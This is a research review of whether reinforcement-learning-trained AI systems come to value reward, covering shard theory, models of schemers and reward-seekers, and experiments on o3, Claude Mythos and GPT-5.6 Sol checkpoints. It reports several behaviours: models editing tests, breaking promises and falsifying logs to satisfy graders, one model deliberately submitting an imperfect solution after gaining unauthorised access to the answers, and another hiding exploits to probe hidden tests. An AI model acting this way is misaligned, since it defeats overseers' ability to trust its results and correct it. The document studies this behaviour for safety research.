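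The condition about the signal rules out specification gaming, in which a model scores well through an unintended solution, such as hard-coding the answers to tests, without touching the signal. Turner thinks nearly all observed "reward hacking" is specification gaming. Commenting on one study of it, he describes the model as optimising for things like passing the tests. A reply to the forum version of his essay describes a motive that is harder to classify, in which models like OpenAI's o3 try to "solve the task" in a sense closer to reward than to what people intended, since tampering with the test code can count as solving it. Such a model might never overwrite its reward, yet behave much like a reward-seeker on ordinary tasks. Turner's prediction could then come true, and Chan could still be right about most of what matters in practice.

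The latent rule allows the world model to represent the score, and if *u(z)* is the total reward, the latent rule and the reward rule are the same. An agent that values its concept of reward therefore satisfies the second thesis's claim that values attach to concepts, but violates its claim that they don't attach to reward. The baby had no concept of reward, so if its values attached to concepts, they didn't attach to reward. But a language model can have that concept, so evidence that its values attach to concepts isn't evidence that they don't attach to reward.

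A reward-seeking model could also have any of several concepts of reward. *Physics of RL* (2026), a mathematical treatment of how reward-seeking might emerge, deliberately leaves open whether a model thinks of reward as what the grader wants, what will update its weights, or a number stored in memory. A model that cares about the stored number might overwrite it, which a model that cares about what the grader wants might regard as cheating.

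### Several motives, one training record

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) presents the selection argument as a causal graph. In a simplified version for a coding agent, the agent's actions affect how many tests pass and what score a learned reward model assigns, which together determine the reward. The reward determines how much influence the motives behind those actions will have once the agent is deployed, and that influence has further consequences in the world. On this account, training favours a motive more strongly the more the resulting actions would increase that motive's influence.

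Three kinds of motive do as well as possible:

| Motive | What it aims at | Does the second thesis hold? |
|---|---|---|
| A kludge, or patchwork | Causes of reward, such as passing tests and pleasing the reward model | Yes |
| Reward-seeking | The reward itself | Only the half about concepts |
| Scheming | A consequence of having influence, such as more paperclips in the long run | Yes |

The kludge is closest to shard theory's picture. The schemer also fits the thesis, though less obviously, because it values paperclips and not reward but seeks reward throughout training to keep its influence. An agent could therefore fit the thesis and still look like a reward maximiser on every training task.

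An agent that does what its developers intended may be less fit than any of these, because it writes correct code even when a test is wrong, and so loses reward. A motive can also be too far removed from what affects training. An agent that wants a high number in the log files earns no reward by editing them if training doesn't use the logs, but it will do well if it can raise the number only by passing tests.

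Since the three can't be told apart from the training record, Mallen and Shlegeris look for other considerations. A single motive that applies everywhere may take fewer parameters to represent than a patchwork of motives, but a patchwork may be faster to run. There are many more possible long-term goals than varieties of reward-seeking, which favours scheming, but training may gradually remove a schemer's reasoning about distant goals if that reasoning never affects what the schemer does. Current models also stay close to what they learned from text, and often never discover the behaviour that would earn the most reward.

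Their argument against the kludge resembles Chan's. Whenever an agent has no specialised motive for a task but knows what would earn reward, training strengthens the more general motive. They also identify a limit that Chan's argument doesn't cover. Developers may use only a few kinds of reward function, in which case one motive for each is enough. In the coin-tossing example, ten families of tasks scored by the same two graders might count as only two tosses.

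Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), by Mallen, argues that reward is only one of several targets close to what training selects. One agent might care about the reward for the whole episode (the set of actions that share a reward). Another might care only about the return on its current action, the discounted sum of the rewards that follow. If a single reward arrives at the end, as is usual for language models, the two behave identically. A third kind cares about its own influence in deployment and will give up reward to keep it. Mallen considers all of them about as plausible as the classic reward-seeker, because each has a simple goal that works across tasks without the schemer's extra reasoning.

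An "honest test" could tell some of them apart. Developers truthfully offer the agent high reward for doing something harmful. An agent that wants reward on this episode accepts, even if it knows the developers will then try to train the tendency away, while an agent that wants influence declines. OpenAI has built a related test in which what the grader rewards conflicts with what the user or developer wants.

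These tests also complicate Byrnes's point about developers. If developers discard every agent that accepts, the remaining agents may include the ones they wanted, along with influence-seekers and schemers that realized they should not accept. Mallen thinks pressure to release a product could push developers to select agents this way.

### When broad training favours reward-seeking

*Physics of RL* treats the emergence of reward-seeking as a race. On each attempt, a model either reasons about reward or doesn't, and either way it can eventually learn to do the task perfectly. In a simplified form, let *p* be the share of attempts with reward-seeking reasoning, *a* the success rate of those attempts and *b* the success rate of the rest. Then

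$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p(1-p)(a-b).$$

Reward-seeking spreads while *a* exceeds *b*, and stops spreading once the model can do the task equally well without it. On a single task, it can prevail in two ways. Reasoning about reward may help from the beginning, provided that ordinary skill doesn't become equally effective too soon. Alternatively, it may have no advantage at first but improve much faster than ordinary skill.

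Adding tasks helps reward-seeking spread if reasoning about reward on one task makes it more common on others. Suppose *p* starts at one in a thousand, and *a* exceeds *b* by 0.2 for ten units of time before the gap closes. The log-odds of reward-seeking rise by 2, so it ends up in only 0.7 per cent of attempts. With ten tasks that each pass on 30 per cent of their effect to every other, the push on each task is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times as strong. The log-odds then rise by 7.4, and reward-seeking ends up in about 62 per cent of attempts. This assumes that ordinary skill does not carry over between tasks. If it did, the gap would close sooner and the gain would be smaller.

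Similarly, in the full model, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be before it takes over. The boundary is close to a straight line when both quantities are on logarithmic scales. The pattern also appears in simulations with tasks that differ from one another, as long as reward-seeking helps on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as ordinary skill. This supports Chan's expectation about broad training, but whether the expectation holds depends on quantities that nobody has measured in a large training run. The model also assumes that ordinary improvement at a task doesn't improve attempts that involve reasoning about reward, which *Physics of RL* itself calls unrealistic. Dropping that assumption would probably make reward-seeking more likely, since attempts that involve reasoning about the grader could then benefit from everything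 else learned in training.

The starting share matters as much as the number of tasks. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026) describes a rich-get-richer effect, in which the strategies a model explores first can determine which solution it learns. A language model's first strategies come largely from the text it was trained on, including text about AIs and reward.

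## What experiments on trained agents show

In early experiments on what trained agents value, Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained small agents in simple games, then separated the goal from something that had always accompanied it. One agent was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right, and it kept running right when the coin was elsewhere. Another was rewarded for reaching cheese that always lay near the top right corner of a maze during training. Afterwards, it often headed for that corner even when the cheese was somewhere else.

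Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, including Turner, took up Chan's suggestion with the maze agent in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023). They first studied its behaviour in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverged. The agent went to the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them. Three distances predicted its choice with 82.4 per cent accuracy: the straight-line distance from the corner to the cheese, the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, and the number of steps from the fork to the cheese. That is over a third fewer errors than always guessing "cheese" would produce. The straight-line distance from the fork mattered even after allowing for the number of steps, so the cheese seems to attract the agent more when it looks close. This fits shard theory, in which influences become active in particular situations.

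Mini and colleagues then examined a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that corresponds to the layout of the maze. In 11 of them, high values marked the position of the cheese. The group replaced the values in these 11 channels with values from other mazes. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the agent's choice mainly through the position of the cheese.

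Raising a single activation in one channel of the network often sent the agent to the matching part of the maze, past the real cheese. The edit worked less well for places far from the route to the top right corner. Moving the cheese itself steered the agent better than any edit, so other parts of the network probably track the cheese too.

We can't tell from these results which of the three ranking rules the agent follows. It saw the whole maze at every step, so we can't distinguish caring about the cheese from responding to its image. It also had no way to pursue reward apart from the maze, such as a button that delivered reward without cheese. The agent gave up reward whenever it chose the corner, but this isn't evidence against Chan's selection argument, because the corner always came with reward in training.

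### Representing a thing and valuing it

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a model-free agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. They found that the agent represents its own future moves, which aren't visible on the board the way the cheese is visible in the maze.

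The researchers trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a concept from a network's internal activity. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would later step onto it, and from which direction. Another predicted whether a box would leave the square, and in which direction. Both did far better than probes given only the board. The predictions also improved when the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move, as we would expect if it used the time to plan.

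Bush and colleagues then changed the agent's plans. In levels with a short and a long route, they added the internal pattern for "never step here" along the short route and a pattern pointing towards the long one. When they edited the network's last layer, the agent took the long route and still solved the puzzle 98.8 per cent of the time, compared with 27.8 per cent when they added random patterns of similar size. When they tried to reroute a box in the same way, the figures were 80.6 and 4.1 per cent.

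Model-free methods can therefore produce agents that plan. So although Turner limited his 2022 argument to these methods, we can infer less from that than it seems about how a trained agent will make its decisions.

The experiment also shows how representing something differs from valuing it. The edits changed the agent's route, but it still put the boxes on the targets. It presumably also represents the walls, since it has to plan around them, but we wouldn't say it values them. Similarly, editing a cheese channel changes where the maze agent takes the cheese to be. An agent that wanted only reward, and expected to find it at the cheese, would go to the same place.

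To learn what an agent values, we need to change its beliefs about what leads to reward while keeping the task the same. This is hard with a maze-solver that has no concept of reward, but possible with a language model.

### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used a method similar to the outcome-devaluation experiments on rats, but instead of changing the value of food, they changed the agent's beliefs about what a grader rewards.

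Suppose we want to know whether a model writes code to please its grader. We train one copy on thousands of invented memos, articles and manuals which state that the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. We train a second copy on similar documents with the preferences swapped, then give both copies the same programming tasks. The documents describe what users and graders prefer but not how AIs behave, so the copies can't just imitate behaviour they have read about.

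The researchers gave the two parties opposite preferences because in early trials, where the documents described only one party, models drew conclusions about the others. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership was given documents saying that EU law favoured a certain style, and it inferred that the leadership would favour that style too. The researchers also avoided stating the grader's preference in the prompt, because a capable model might recognise this as a test.

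Let $R_1$ be how often a behaviour occurs in the copy that believes the grader rewards it, and $R_2$ how often it occurs in the copy that believes the grader rewards the opposite. The measure is the log-odds gap

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}.$$

A positive gap means the grader has more influence than its rival. A gap of zero means they have equal influence, possibly none. Log-odds are useful because a rate already close to 0 or 100 per cent has little room to move.

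Højmark and colleagues applied the method to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, which are copies saved partway through training. These came from training aimed at capabilities, without safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a file-editing tool, and then finds that it can't finish its coding task without the tool. The documents set the grader against OpenAI's leadership, with one wanting the task finished and the other wanting honesty. The model broke its promise at these rates:

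| Checkpoint | Believes grader rewards finishing the task | Believes grader rewards honesty | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

For the late checkpoint, the odds of a broken promise were about 6.7 (0.87/0.13) under one belief about what the grader rewards and about 0.1 (0.09/0.91) under the other. The natural logarithms of these odds are 1.9 and −2.3, which gives the gap of 4.2. The difference in belief changed the odds by a factor of about 68, compared with about 2 in the early checkpoint.

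Three simpler explanations don't fit the results. A drive to finish the task would have led the model to break its promise under both beliefs, and a priority on honesty would have led it to keep the promise under both. Loyalty to OpenAI's leadership would have led to the opposite of what the late checkpoint did. A second test, in which the model could falsify safety records to avoid a penalty, showed a similar pattern.

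The two copies received the same task, so the difference came from what they believed about a grader they couldn't see. This is good evidence that a latent concept can guide a language model's behaviour, as in the second thesis. But the concept here is of what the grader rewards, and under that thesis values mostly attach to other things. If the late checkpoint values the grader's verdict for its own sake, only the part of the thesis about concepts is true of it on these tasks. If it follows the grader to protect some other goal, the whole thesis could still be true of it. The method can't distinguish these cases, because the model would follow the grader in both.

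### How far to trust the measurement

Later checkpoints may simply learn more from documents of any kind, so Højmark and colleagues compared four checkpoints on harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, and set every pair of authorities against each other. Averaged over 14 evaluations, the gap in favour of the grader grew during training, whether it was paired with users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. The gaps between the other three changed much less. The gap in favour of the grader clearly grew on short Python tasks and the promise test, but results were mixed on two other coding evaluations.

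The researchers also tested the method on models whose aims they knew. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to please users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right target each time. But on three other evaluations, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues suggest that its training hadn't fully worked, which is plausible because the original model already favoured the grader. Still, the result means that a small gap in the grader's favour isn't strong evidence of reward-seeking, and that changes between checkpoints are more reliable than absolute values.

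A further check used models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks, where they learned to pass tests by editing the test files. This training raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. The documents didn't mention editing tests, and a model that had learned only to edit tests should not have changed its coding style to suit the grader. Training on one way of cheating seems to have made the models, or at least gpt-oss-120b, more inclined to satisfy the grader's preferences in general.

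The evidence about how reward-seeking grows comes from a single training run and checkpoints that OpenAI did not release. Most of the tasks were short programming tasks, where RL has probably been most intense. The models sometimes failed to recall the documents during a task, so a small gap may reflect poor recall rather than indifference to the grader. Training on documents might also change more than the intended belief, and the researchers did not broadly compare the original and altered models on unrelated tasks.

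### Tampering with the reward

Turner's prediction concerns models that try to influence the reward signal itself. There is much less evidence of this than of models writing code to suit their grader, which leaves the signal alone. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Anthropic researchers trained Claude on increasingly serious forms of gaming and then gave it the chance to rewrite its own reward function. It did so in well under one per cent of about 33,000 trials. Turner cites this as support for his view.

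The result counts against the idea that models seize control of their reward whenever they can. It is weaker evidence about whether they value reward, because a model that does may not notice the opportunity or may expect to be caught. A model that cares what its grader wants may also see rewriting the reward function as failing the task. The late o3 checkpoint could therefore refuse to tamper and still follow the grader in the promise test.

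More recent models have gone further than hard-coding answers. Højmark and colleagues cite a case in which a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted an imperfect solution because a perfect score might look suspicious. They also cite a June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests, and METR detected more cheating by it than by any other public model evaluated with the same setup.

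These cases lie between specification gaming and tampering, because the models attacked or deceived the grading process but didn't overwrite the score. Turner counts deceiving whatever assigns the reward as an attempt to influence the signal, so the Mythos episode comes closer to his criteria than hard-coded answers do. It still falls well short, because he asks for a reliable pattern and this happened only once.

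### Reasoning about graders

Some models explicitly discuss the grader in their written reasoning. In *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* (2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, Bronson Schoen of the safety lab Apollo Research and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI studied o3 during the same capabilities training. They define metagaming as reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the story a task presents. An example is reasoning about whether hidden tests will run on code the model has been asked to write.

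Metagaming increased during training on tests of both alignment and capabilities. In one environment it increased while the length of the model's reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't explain it. The model also searched its files for a grader more often. But in a test that asked the model to fill in a survey honestly, its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it started, even though it reasoned much more about oversight.

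Reasoning about reward or the grader also doesn't show that a model wants reward. Turner points out that a model may use "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or may be imitating how AIs talk in its training text. In an environment where the model could falsify logs, this reasoning, called metagaming, fell from 54.9 per cent of samples in the late checkpoint to 2.7 per cent in the released o3, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the released model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had learned not to write down its thoughts about the grader.

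One critic objected that the concept of metagaming depends on what the author of a prompt had in mind. Someone who sets a model an exam question may expect it to think about how the answer will be marked, or may regard that as outside the exercise. To work out which was meant, the model already has to think about that person and their purposes. In one published example, o3 faced an ambiguous question about whether a text was part of a process by which developers oversee it. o3 tried to recall the dataset the question came from, which the critic thought was a sensible way to find out what the question meant.

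Schoen replied that the concept was loose but many cases were clearer, such as a model avoiding cheating because an unmentioned monitor might catch it. The objection is a good reason not to treat the rate of metagaming as a rate of reward-seeking. It is weaker against the experiments with invented documents, which measure what models do when their beliefs change. The critic accepts that models adapt to what they believe the grader wants.

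Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes using a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text to look for thoughts about graders that the model doesn't write down. In coding environments where a model could easily exploit the grader, the tool's output showed increasing awareness of being graded during training. The tool flagged far more episodes than a monitor that read only the model's written reasoning. These measurements came from a somewhat different version of Mythos 5, so the released model may have developed differently.

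The researchers then compared the model's internal activity on a sentence about writing code with its activity on similar sentences that mentioned grading, and used the difference to steer the model away from thoughts of a grader. The steered model was less likely to present minor decisions as judgement calls, praise its own conduct or announce that it was following instructions. Its reward for behaviour also fell. The content of its solutions changed little, and Anthropic saw no large increase in misaligned behaviour.

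So the model's representation of a grader affects its behaviour, but the effect could come from habits triggered by signs of grading. The critic points out that Claude keeps using such phrases even when users have convinced it that they dislike them and it can explain why the phrases don't work. A model trying to please someone would change its approach. The o3 checkpoints did change their behaviour to match a new belief about the grader, which habit alone can't explain.

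Where a model is working also seems to matter. Anthropic found little awareness of grading in transcripts of the model's use inside the company. OpenAI confirmed metagaming in only about 0.01 per cent of sampled conversations with its coding tool Codex and 0.03 per cent of sampled ChatGPT replies. The critic reports that GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't cheat in their daily work, and suggests that models pursue reward mainly in tasks that look as if they will be scored. Schoen disagreed, saying models cheat fairly regularly in ordinary coding.

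If the critic is right, the pursuit of reward in these models resembles a shard, since it activates in situations like those where training reinforced it. The second thesis could then be true of most of a model's shards even if a reward shard controls the model's behavior whenever the model expects to be graded.
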